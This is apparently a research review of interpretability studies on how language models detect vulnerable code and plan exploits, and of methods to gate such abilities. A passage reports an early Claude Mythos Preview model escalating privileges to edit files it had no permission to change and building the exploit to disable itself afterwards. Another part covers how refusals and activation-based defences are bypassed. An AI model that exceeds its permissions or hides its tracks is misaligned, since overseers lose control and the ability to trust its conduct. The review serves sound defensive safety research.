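The tool replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that takes what goes into an MLP and uses features to imitate what comes out. The tool runs the prompt, notes which features are active and holds the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a later target feature $t$ is then

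$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \,(v_{\text{in},t})^\top J_\ell \, v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activity, and $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the stream and the attention heads carry that addition to the target's layer and token, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the pattern that activates the target. The formula sums over layers because one source can write to several. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers remove the weak arrows and group similar features.

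Transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so these graphs leave out some of the computation. Because the tool freezes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head moved it. The graphs also describe a substitute model, so researchers have to confirm the main arrows by intervening on the real one.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from graphs of this kind for only about a quarter of their prompts, and each graph covers a single token. Most tokens in an exploit are routine syntax, so a researcher might need to explain only a handful of important choices. If there were five, and each had an independent one-in-four chance of yielding a clear graph, the chance of understanding all five would be about 0.1%. The true figure should be higher because successes probably cluster, but researchers still seem far from fully explaining how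 a model wrote a single exploit.

A gate may not need a full account, only a motif that the model can't do without.

### A circuit for recognising vulnerable code

The best-known attempt to find a security circuit studied how a model detects vulnerable code. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) applied Circuit Tracer to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. They had the model label 472 C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, without extra training for the task. Half of the functions had a known flaw.

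They began with the attention heads, scoring each head $h$ by how differently it behaved on the two kinds of code:

$$I_h = (\bar{m}_{TP} - \bar{m}_{TN}) + 0.5\,(\bar{H}_{TN} - \bar{H}_{TP})$$

$TP$ and $TN$ stand for the vulnerable and safe functions, respectively, that the model labelled correctly. $\bar{m}$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar{H}$ measures how widely the head spreads its attention. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code.

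The five highest-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues call them "safety detectors". They propose that the model detects signs of careful programming, such as a check on the size of an input, and labels code vulnerable when it detects none. They also found 20 neurons in layer 7 that were more active on vulnerable code.

All of that evidence is correlational. To test necessity, they ablated parts of the model and reran it on functions it had originally labelled correctly, so every baseline is 100%.

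| Part removed | Vulnerable code recognised | Safe code recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% | 76.4% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% | 75.7% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% | 48.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% | 82.3% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% | 85.9% |

By the formula above, layer 11 has a necessity score of 0.94 for recognising vulnerable code, and the 20 neurons score 0.49. The neurons' score is more striking because they make up less than 0.2% of their layer.

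The study's main limitation for gating is that the model had to notice flaws but never had to exploit one. Defenders need to notice flaws as much as attackers do, so switching the circuit off would make the model worse at code review and might barely affect someone who already has a flaw to exploit.

### How specific the detection circuit is

Al Atiiq and colleagues tested no other ability, such as whether Gemma could still summarise a function or continue a line of code without layer 11. They also don't compare the 20 neurons with 20 random ones. Recognising safe code can't serve as a control, because "safe" is the other answer to the same question.

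The figures for layer 11 suggest general damage. Without that layer, the model recognised 6.0% of the vulnerable functions but got 35.1% of the safe ones wrong. If every wrong answer was the opposite label, the damaged model called safe code vulnerable almost six times as often as it called vulnerable code vulnerable. Losing a flaw detector shouldn't have that effect, so removing the layer probably disrupted the model's answers more broadly. The figures for layer 7 have the same problem. The 20 neurons look more selective, since removing them made the model get only 5.9% of the safe functions wrong.

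The choice of test functions may also exaggerate the effects. The model had labelled all of them correctly before ablation, so ablation could only lower the scores. Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses or close calls, which almost any ablation could flip.

### The model's default answer

Al Atiiq and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what the model does by default when it has little evidence. They write in their discussion of the safety detectors that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it finds no familiar sign of safety, but when discussing layer 11 they suggest that the default is neutral or safe and that this layer actively signals a flaw.

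The ablation results fit better with the model labelling code safe by default. The head in layer 0 is one of the five supposed safety detectors. If the model labels code vulnerable whenever these detectors don't activate, removing one should make it label more code vulnerable. But with the head removed, its recognition of vulnerable functions fell to 61.5%, and it still recognised 95.1% of the safe ones. Other detectors might have compensated, but that wouldn't explain why recognition of vulnerable code fell.

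The table also allows an inference about how good the intact model was. Overall accuracy is an average of the two recognition rates, weighted by how many functions of each kind were in the test. If $w$ is the share that were vulnerable, the layer 11 figures give

$$w = \frac{64.9 - 48.9}{64.9 - 6.0} \approx 0.27$$

So only about 27% of the test functions were vulnerable, although the full set was evenly split. Al Atiiq and colleagues give the layer 11 recognition rate more exactly as 6.02%. The full set had only 236 safe functions, so at that share the test had fewer than 90 vulnerable ones, and 5 out of 83 is the only fraction in that range that rounds to 6.02%. Counts of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions reproduce every percentage in the table to within 0.1 points.

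Al Atiiq and colleagues do not state these counts. They describe the test set as "a subset" of the correctly labelled functions, so they may have left some out. But if they used all of them, the intact model caught 83 of 236 flaws (about 35%), recognised 222 of 236 safe functions (about 94%), and labelled roughly four fifths of all the functions safe. The "100%" at the top of the table would then be the score of a weak detector tested only on functions it had labelled correctly, and the circuit would explain how Gemma spots the minority of flaws it catches.

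### Recurrence across kinds of flaw

A motif should appear across many kinds of flaw. Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that a shared core of safety detectors works alongside extra circuitry for each type of flaw, but their evidence is thin. Code with concurrency flaws, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with one another, produced 70% more active units than code with memory flaws, but the comparison used only 9 functions with concurrency flaws and 124 with memory flaws. The number of active units also tends to rise with code length, so it is weak evidence of whether the same units recur.

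They describe the circuit as sparse because only 16.1% of the nodes they examined were active, but transcoders are built to keep most features inactive on any prompt. The figure also comes from a graph of one buffer overflow, so it isn't evidence that the model uses the same nodes for other flaws.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the decision happens in a particular place in the model. The researchers inserted the average activation from safe functions into runs on vulnerable ones, one layer at a time. This flipped fewer than 20% of the answers in the first ten layers, but more than 45% at layer 14. Pushing the model towards answering "vulnerable" on safe code took a considerably stronger intervention. Layer 14 therefore seems to represent much of the model's judgment about whether code is vulnerable, but the experiment doesn't isolate the parts that compute it.

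### What makes a model write insecure code

A newer study, *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026), looks at code generation, which is closer to exploit writing. The study uses 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs, covering five kinds of flaw, collected from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 attention heads.

They trained probes to tell safe from vulnerable code using the activations of each layer and each head. Then they took the 256 heads with the most accurate probes for each kind of flaw and switched them off one at a time. For each head they measured the change in the model's preference for the safe program:

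$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[(L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{vuln}})_{\text{head off}} - (L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{vuln}})_{\text{intact}}\big]$$

$L$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a program. If $\Delta$ is negative, the head normally favours safe code.

Probes on the best layers were 71–87% accurate, but a head's probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of switching the head off, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. For every kind of flaw, the head with the largest effect ranked between about 65th and 250th of the 256 heads by probe accuracy. A developer who used probe accuracy on insecure code to choose which heads to gate would have missed the most influential ones.

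Yan and Yao also looked for heads that affect whether the program works. In their best settings, the heads most important for security and those most important for correctness overlapped by 2 of 32 for one kind of flaw and 25 of 64 for another. The kind of flaw may therefore affect how cleanly one can separate a security behaviour from ordinary coding skill.

This is causal evidence with a partial check on specificity, and it goes further than most work on code security. As Yan and Yao acknowledge, it doesn't identify a circuit, because they removed each head alone and didn't trace how the heads work together. They also skipped the 768 heads with less accurate probes, any of which might matter more. And writing code that fails to check a user's input is a common programming mistake, which is quite different from working out how to exploit one.

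*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a "code security" direction in the same Llama model that lined up with secure tokens and pointed away from insecure ones. It used this kind of direction to steer code generation, but a single direction isn't a circuit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports only correlations. It trained simple classifiers on SAE features from two small models to separate buggy functions from patched ones. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89, but the test set was only a fifth of a 90-bug collection, or about 36 snippets. The best score on another collection was 0.67. Most of the bugs were general programming errors, so the features may track mistakes of any kind.

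### Features active while Mythos Preview planned an exploit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview seems to be the only source to directly examine a model's internals while it writes an exploit. In an internal coding session, an early version of the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search for a workaround, it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, which is called privilege escalation. The model also designed the exploit to disable itself after running.

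Anthropic examined the session with an SAE trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Features associated with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active while the model composed its plan. Features related to manipulation and concealment became active when it cleaned up afterwards. A second tool, which turns activations into short English descriptions, produced phrases about an exploit chain and malicious code. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details.

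This is the relevant behaviour in a highly capable model, and nobody had asked for an exploit, so the features can't simply reflect the user's request. But the evidence is a correlation in one session. Anthropic ran steering experiments on other misbehaviour but reports none for this episode, so we don't know whether the model would have failed to build the exploit without these features. Features from a single layer also can't make up a circuit, because they don't show what activated them or what they affected.

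Specificity is just as uncertain. The same features might be active when an engineer asks the model to fix the weakness it used here, or to explain a piece of malware. Anthropic had a similar problem when it used SAE features to search training transcripts for bad behaviour, and had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. A gate on a "malware" feature could easily make the same mistake as text filters that react to the word "unsafe".

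The episode also shows how varied exploits are. The model escalated its privileges by tampering with a configuration file, without the memory corruption that the harder stages of ExploitBench require. If the two kinds of exploit share a motif, it is probably abstract, such as a plan to get around a restriction. A feature that abstract would presumably also be active in plenty of legitimate security work.

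### What a direct test would take

Researchers could use ExploitBench to run the missing experiment. They could record a strong model's activations on some of the 41 flaws and look for features that recur when the model moves from triggering a flaw to controlling memory. They would then ablate those features while the model works on the remaining flaws and, as a control, separately ablate random features of similar size and activity. If exploit construction has its own circuit, the model without the recurring features should rarely gain control of memory, but should still trigger flaws about as often as before and write good patches for them.

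A test of this size could reveal a large effect but could not show that a gate is precise. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of 41 flaws, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 77% to 96%. A gate that spoiled one legitimate task in 20 could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample, and where attacks are rare, the acceptable rate may be closer to one in 10,000. Researchers would need thousands of ordinary debugging and patching tasks to measure a rate that low.

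The experiment also requires access to the activations of a model that can build exploits. Most circuit studies use small open models such as Gemma-2-2b, but in May several much larger commercial models got no further than triggering a flaw. Lee and Brumley paid about $204 per run for Mythos Preview, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws would cost roughly $25,000 for every set of features tested. An AI company could easily afford that, and Anthropic already has the model and an SAE trained on it.

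## Ways to gate a circuit in a trained model

Researchers have not isolated a circuit for exploit writing, but they have built gates for other behaviours, mainly answering harmful requests and recalling facts about biological weapons. Most of these gates don't require isolating a circuit. Some gates change activations while the model runs, and others rewrite part of its weights.

### Refusal gates and ability gates

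A refusal gate makes the model more likely to decline a request, such as one to write an exploit. The model is still able to write the exploit, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can use the model's full ability. An ability gate makes the model bad at the task, so its attempts to write the exploit fail.

Mistakes by the two kinds of gate also differ in how easy they are to notice. An engineer who is wrongly refused knows it and can appeal or use another tool. If an ability gate acts by mistake, the engineer may get a patch that looks fine but doesn't work.

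This table lists the main methods, starting with those that change the model least.

| Method | What it changes | When it acts | Kind of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static feature clamping | Activations | At any token where a chosen feature is active | Ability |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | Activations | On inputs where chosen features are active often enough | Ability |
| Conditional activation steering | Activations | On inputs that match a chosen direction | Refusal |
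| Circuit breakers | Weights, through small trained additions | Always in place, trained to disrupt harmful answers | Ability |
| C-Δθ | Weights of selected components | Always in place, trained to refuse one category of request | Refusal |

Gating methods that act on activations leave the underlying knowledge in the weights, so the model regains the ability when the developer removes the gate.

### Clamping features

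Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, made an early attempt to build an ability gate from SAE features. They used two small Google models and the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma-2b-it, one of the two models.

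To choose features, they measured how often each one was active on texts related to bioweapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active too often on Wikipedia and took the ones most often active on the hazardous texts. Whenever a chosen feature was active at a token, they "clamped" it, which means that they set it to a fixed negative value $-c$. In terms of the SAE equation, this changes the activation $h$ to

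$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S,\ f_i > 0} (f_i + c)\, v_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen features, $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $v_i$ is its direction. If a feature's activity is 3, ablating it subtracts $3v_i$, while clamping it to −20 subtracts $23v_i$.

Farrell and colleagues studied one feature that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%, but when they clamped it to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer that much probability.

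The usual ablation test showed that the model barely needed this feature to answer the question. The clamp worked by pushing the feature's activation far in the opposite direction. If a model fails when a feature is clamped, that doesn't show the feature was part of the mechanism.

The researchers also tested whether the direction of the push mattered by keeping the biology features as triggers but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen features. This removed much less knowledge in Gemma-2-2b-it, so the direction seems to matter there. In the older Gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, which suggests that the biology features only detected the subject and any large push then disrupted the answer.

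Clamping 10 to 20 features removed a large share of the knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text and is meant to preserve them elsewhere. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the interventions on them would have to improve.

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used ten biology features as the trigger and a feature associated with refusal as the target. If any of the biology features rose above a small threshold, they set the refusal feature to −500. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell, from 57.1% to 53.5%. With RMU, the model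 scored 31.5% on biology and lost no general knowledge.

Despite its name, the "Refusal Clamp" method limits what the model can do rather than making it refuse. It pushes the refusal feature down, and in a small adversarial test the model produced gibberish instead of declining.

### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

Static clamping acts on one token at a time, so a single mention of a virus in a history question could trigger it. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a three-step method that makes the clamp depend on the whole input.

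The first is to choose the features. For each feature $j$, the method compares its average squared activity on the text to forget with that on ordinary text:

$$r_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[f_j^2]}{\max\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[f_j^2],\ \varepsilon\big)}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method keeps features whose ratio is in the top 5% or 10%, then selects the 10 to 30 of these that are most active on the text to forget. Muhamed and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this ratio equals the feature's relative effect on the model's output for the two kinds of text. Because the ratio measures only relative effect, a feature that barely affects any answer can still have a high ratio.

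Next, the method measures how much of an input activates those features. For an input of $T$ tokens, it calculates the share of tokens at which at least one chosen feature is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_j(h_t) > 0 \text{ for some } j \in S\big]$$

Finally, if $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it clamps all the chosen features to $-c$ at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.2, a 20-token question with chosen features active at 9 tokens has $\rho = 0.45$ and triggers the clamp. If they were active at only 2 tokens, $\rho$ would be 0.1 and the clamp would not apply.

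Muhamed and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2b-it, again using only questions the model reliably answered correctly. The "general knowledge" questions in this table are a selection from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100% | 100% |
| Static clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
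| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

This is a large improvement over static clamping, and much of it seems to come from the check on the whole input. Without the check, strong clamps could remove the biology knowledge but also lowered general accuracy. The figures are somewhat optimistic because, for every method, the researchers report the setting that did best on the test questions.

Because Muhamed and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on Wikipedia text, the clamp has a built-in false positive rate of about 5% on those texts. That is about 500 times the highest acceptable rate in the earlier example of rare attacks, which was one in 10,500. Clamping on a harmless text doesn't always spoil the answer. A developer can also raise the threshold to reduce false positives, but the researchers found that higher thresholds let more hazardous questions through.

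They also prove that thresholding $\rho$ is the best test at any false positive rate. The proof assumes that the odds of an input being hazardous depend only on $\rho$ and never fall as it rises. That is a poor assumption for dual-use work, where a request to exploit a bug and a request to patch it might activate the same features on the same share of tokens. No threshold on $\rho$ could then separate them.

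### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a refusal gate from two directions. A condition vector $c$ detects a kind of request, and a behaviour vector $v$ pushes the model towards refusing. The rule for an activation $h$ is

$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\, \alpha v$$

The projection $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$. The similarity, $\text{sim}$, is the cosine of the angle between the projection and $h$. The function $f$ equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

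Suppose an activation has only three numbers, with $c = (1, 0, 0)$, $v = (0, 0, 1)$, $\theta = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 4$. The rule then adds 4 to the last number if the similarity exceeds 0.7.

- For $h = (4, 3, 0)$, the part along $c$ is $(4, 0, 0)$. The length of $h$ is 5, so the similarity is $4/5 = 0.8$. The condition holds, and $h$ becomes $(4, 3, 4)$.
- For $h = (3, 4, 0)$, the part along $c$ is $(3, 0, 0)$ and the similarity is $3/5 = 0.6$. The condition fails, and $h$ stays as it is.

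The test doesn't use the last number, and the first number doesn't change, so a developer can use one refusal direction with many conditions. The rule can combine conditions, as in "if the request is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse". A developer can also reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything except one subject.

Lee and colleagues found $v$ by pairing 100 ordinary instructions with the openings of 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers. They recorded the activations and took the direction along which the activations varied most. They found $c$ the same way from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups.

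On one open model, Hermes 2 Pro, the gate raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. On a Qwen model, the two rates rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and from 0% to 2.2%. Without the condition, the same refusal vector made models refuse harmless and harmful prompts alike.

Those harmless prompts were easy to tell from the harmful ones because they came from a general collection of instructions, which included a request to name two countries that use the euro. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to a single subject, the restriction worked better for subjects whose prompts differed more from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions. Requests to exploit a bug would presumably be even harder to tell from requests to patch it.

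A gate can also use SAE features to make a model refuse requests. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used features from Qwen3 models to steer them towards refusal. They wanted the models to refuse every request, harmful or not, so the experiment tests whether steering can cause refusal, but not whether it can restrict refusal to harmful requests.

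### Steering compared with simpler methods

Clamping and steering both assume that a feature or direction gives a developer good control over the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *AxBench* on 500 concepts and two Gemma models. They took the concepts from lists of SAE feature labels, so each one was supposed to have a matching feature.

For the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept was present, whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

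$$\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

which is zero if any one score is zero. A method therefore can't do well by forcing the concept in and ruining the answer.

In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. Its result is the probability that it scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

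| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA and prompting both steered far better than SAE features. A probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. Yan and Yao found a similar result in code generation, where a head's probe accuracy was almost unrelated to its effect. These results support the design of conditional steering, which uses separate directions to detect and to act.

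AxBench's scores are weaker evidence against gates than they appear. The benchmark tested how well methods add a concept, while a gate usually has to suppress one. Prompting is also a weak defence against someone trying to get around the developer's instructions, so it is fairer to compare gates with fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

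In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on the problem with labels by matching features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept a feature only if it was active on most posts with the tag and on few others, and only if there was evidence that it affected the model's output. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but still scored below prompting.

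The method kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Its results show that some SAE features are good controls, but a developer who wants to gate exploit writing can't switch to another concept just because its feature works better.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the gate into the model's weights. The method, representation rerouting, trains a LoRA adapter on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers. The other contains ordinary conversations, plus examples of correct refusals if the model already refuses harmful requests.

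Let $r_0(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $r(x)$ those of the model in training. On a harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r_0(x_s), r(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations away from the ones that used to produce harmful answers, and stops once they are at right angles. On an ordinary text $x_r$, the retain loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

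$$L_r = \lVert r_0(x_r) - r(x_r) \rVert_2$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

Training starts with only the loss that reroutes harmful activations, then gradually gives more weight to the loss that keeps ordinary activations unchanged. By the end, the two losses have equal weight.

The researchers choose the examples, and training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss. Despite its name, the method does not identify the circuit, or even the heads or neurons, that produced the harmful answers. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attempts to find and remove harmful circuits had proved insufficient.

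The method is mainly an ability gate. If an attacker gets the model to start a harmful answer, the rerouted activations tend to make the rest incoherent. The researchers removed the harmful requests from many training examples, leaving only the answers, so that the gate would respond to the harmful content even after an attacker got past the model's refusals.

On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over nine kinds of attack and one test without an attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Researchers have since proposed attacks on defences that work through activations, though Muhamed and colleagues say these typically require access to the model's internals.

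A developer could try the same training on cybersecurity, with exploits in the harmful set, and patches, bug reports and tests in the ordinary set. The two losses would show how separable the tasks are. If the model represents an exploit and a patch for the same bug in nearly the same way, training can't change the first representation while preserving the second.

### Editing the weights of a circuit

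C-Δθ comes closest to the original proposal because it looks for a circuit and then changes only that circuit. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used it to make models refuse one category of request at a time. The categories were crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content.

They begin by running the model twice on each harmful prompt, once with the opening of a refusal added and once with the opening of a compliant answer. An attribution method called EAP-IG then estimates how much each MLP channel contributes to the difference between the two runs. A channel here is one path by which an MLP block writes to the residual stream, with its own column of weights. It estimates the effect of replacing a channel's value from the refusal run with its value from the compliant run, by adding up gradients at several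 points between the two. This handles large changes better than the single-gradient estimate that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used. Averaged over $N$ prompts, the score of channel $u$ is

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\text{score}_i(u)|$$

The circuit consists of the top 15–20% of channels. Their weights make up less than 5% of the model's total, though 5% of an eight-billion-parameter model is still 400 million weights.

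The researchers then train two copies of the model and allow only the circuit's weights to change. One copy, $\theta^+$, learns to begin its answers to the harmful prompts with refusals, and the other, $\theta^-$, learns to begin them with compliance. The edited model is the original, $\theta_0$, plus a multiple of the difference between them:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

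The result is an ordinary set of weights that runs without extra software, but like other weight edits, it affects every user.

Kasliwal and colleagues' method is a refusal gate, because the circuit they find separates refusing from complying. The edit leaves in place the other parts of the model, which are used to plan a crime or write legal advice.

C-Δθ was compared with three other methods on six models. The table below shows the results for crime on two of those models. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then on harmless ones.

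| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.2% / 1.2% | 34.8% / 0.4% |
| Steering without a condition | 84.6% / 25.0% | 90.2% / 68.0% |
| Conditional steering | 81.8% / 1.8% | 78.4% / 19.4% |
| Same weight edit without the circuit | 86.0% / 15.4% | 83.0% / 3.0% |
| C-Δθ | 83.6% / 2.6% | 90.8% / 2.8% |

The method's main strength is that it does well on both models. Conditional steering is about as good on Llama but wrongly refuses almost a fifth of harmless prompts on Gemma. Editing all the MLP output weights, without restricting the edit to a circuit, does badly only on Llama.

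C-Δθ was weaker in other categories. Across all 30 combinations of model and category, it refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of harmful prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues report that it refused 0.6–12.8% of harmless prompts, but their results include a rate of 15.8% for legal advice on Gemma-2-9B. The low refusal rates for harmful prompts were all for health and legal advice, where permitted and forbidden requests are most alike. C-Δθ may therefore also do poorly on exploit writing, where the two are similarly hard to tell apart.

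The harmless prompts may also have been too easy. With plain steering, Gemma-3-4B refused exactly 68.0% of them in every category, which suggests that all five categories shared one set of harmless prompts. If so, the legal results don't measure how often the edited model refuses acceptable legal questions.

### How much the circuit contributed

Kasliwal and colleagues tested whether the choice of channels mattered by applying the same training to the lowest-scoring channels. On Llama-3.1-8B, training the real circuit produced refusal rates about 20 percentage points higher on average than training those channels, so the attribution scores are informative.

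But editing the lowest-scoring channels also worked surprisingly well. It raised refusals of crime prompts on Llama from 42.2% to 65.0%, more than half the gain from editing the real circuit. On Gemma-3-4B, it produced 70.6% refusal for sexual content, against 74.2% with the real circuit, and both versions refused 3.2% of harmless prompts. Training can apparently teach refusal through many parts of a model, including parts that previously had little to do with it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that a developer has found the right circuit.

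The circuits for different categories also overlapped heavily. For two circuits $A$ and $B$, the researchers measured the number of channels in both divided by the number in either one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was 0.571, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 73% of their channels. Two random selections of a fifth of the channels would share about 20%. Because of this overlap, an edit for one category also increased refusals in others. After the crime edit, for example, Llama refused 90% of a small set of harmful health prompts, up from 50%.

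That spillover may be welcome when all the categories are harmful. But it suggests that a refusal circuit is too general a target for a developer who wants to block exploits and allow everything else in security.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) uses the same attribution method, EAP-IG, to gate an ability. It looks for the parts of a model that hold hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and edits those parts to remove the knowledge. This is closer to gating a dangerous capability than C-Δθ is, but the tests were all multiple-choice. The paper also reports that earlier unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per weight, a common way to run it on cheaper hardware.

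### Gates tested on cybersecurity

Several researchers have gated cybersecurity knowledge, but nobody appears to have published a test of a gate on exploit construction. Researchers usually measure cybersecurity knowledge with the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a gate that moves activations away from patterns associated with the text to be forgotten. On Zephyr-7B, an open model, the gate lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while general knowledge accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. On the 275 questions that Gemma-2-2b-it reliably answered correctly, Dynamic SAE Guardrails lowered accuracy to 26.7%, while RMU left it at 88.0%.

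Scores near 25% look like success, but they may be too low. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people reviewed 128 of the questions and judged 20 of them harmless. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. A gate that removed only dangerous knowledge should leave the model able to answer those. For a model that starts at 58% accuracy on the whole test, the expected score after perfect removal is about

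$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

The same reasoning applies to Dynamic SAE Guardrails, where the unmodified model got every test question right. If the share of harmless questions was similar, a precise gate should have left accuracy at

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 1 \times 20}{128} \approx 37\%$$

The actual figure was 26.7%. On 275 questions, a ten-point gap is unlikely to be chance, so the gate probably removed basic computing knowledge as well. Zephyr's 26.5% is also below the roughly 28% this calculation gives for a model starting at 43.1%, but that gap could be noise.

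The way Muhamed and colleagues chose their features makes this more likely. For cybersecurity, they took the text for the model to forget from GitHub repositories and the ordinary text from Wikipedia. Features that are active on GitHub and barely active on Wikipedia could easily be features for computer code in general. Their test of general knowledge wouldn't have revealed this, because for the cybersecurity experiment they replaced the college computer science questions with college biology. So the 99.7% that the model kept on that test is no evidence that it could still program.

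A better experiment would use harmless code as the ordinary text, then test the model on debugging and patching. It would also need to replace the multiple-choice questions, because a model that answers a question about a hacking tool incorrectly might still build an exploit through extended trial and error.

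## What else changes when a feature is suppressed or amplified

The gate that removed cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2b-it probably removed some harmless computing knowledge too. Suppressing a feature that represents a dangerous act might also weaken a model's restraint, because the model may use that feature to decide against the act.

### Steering a "risky code" feature in both directions

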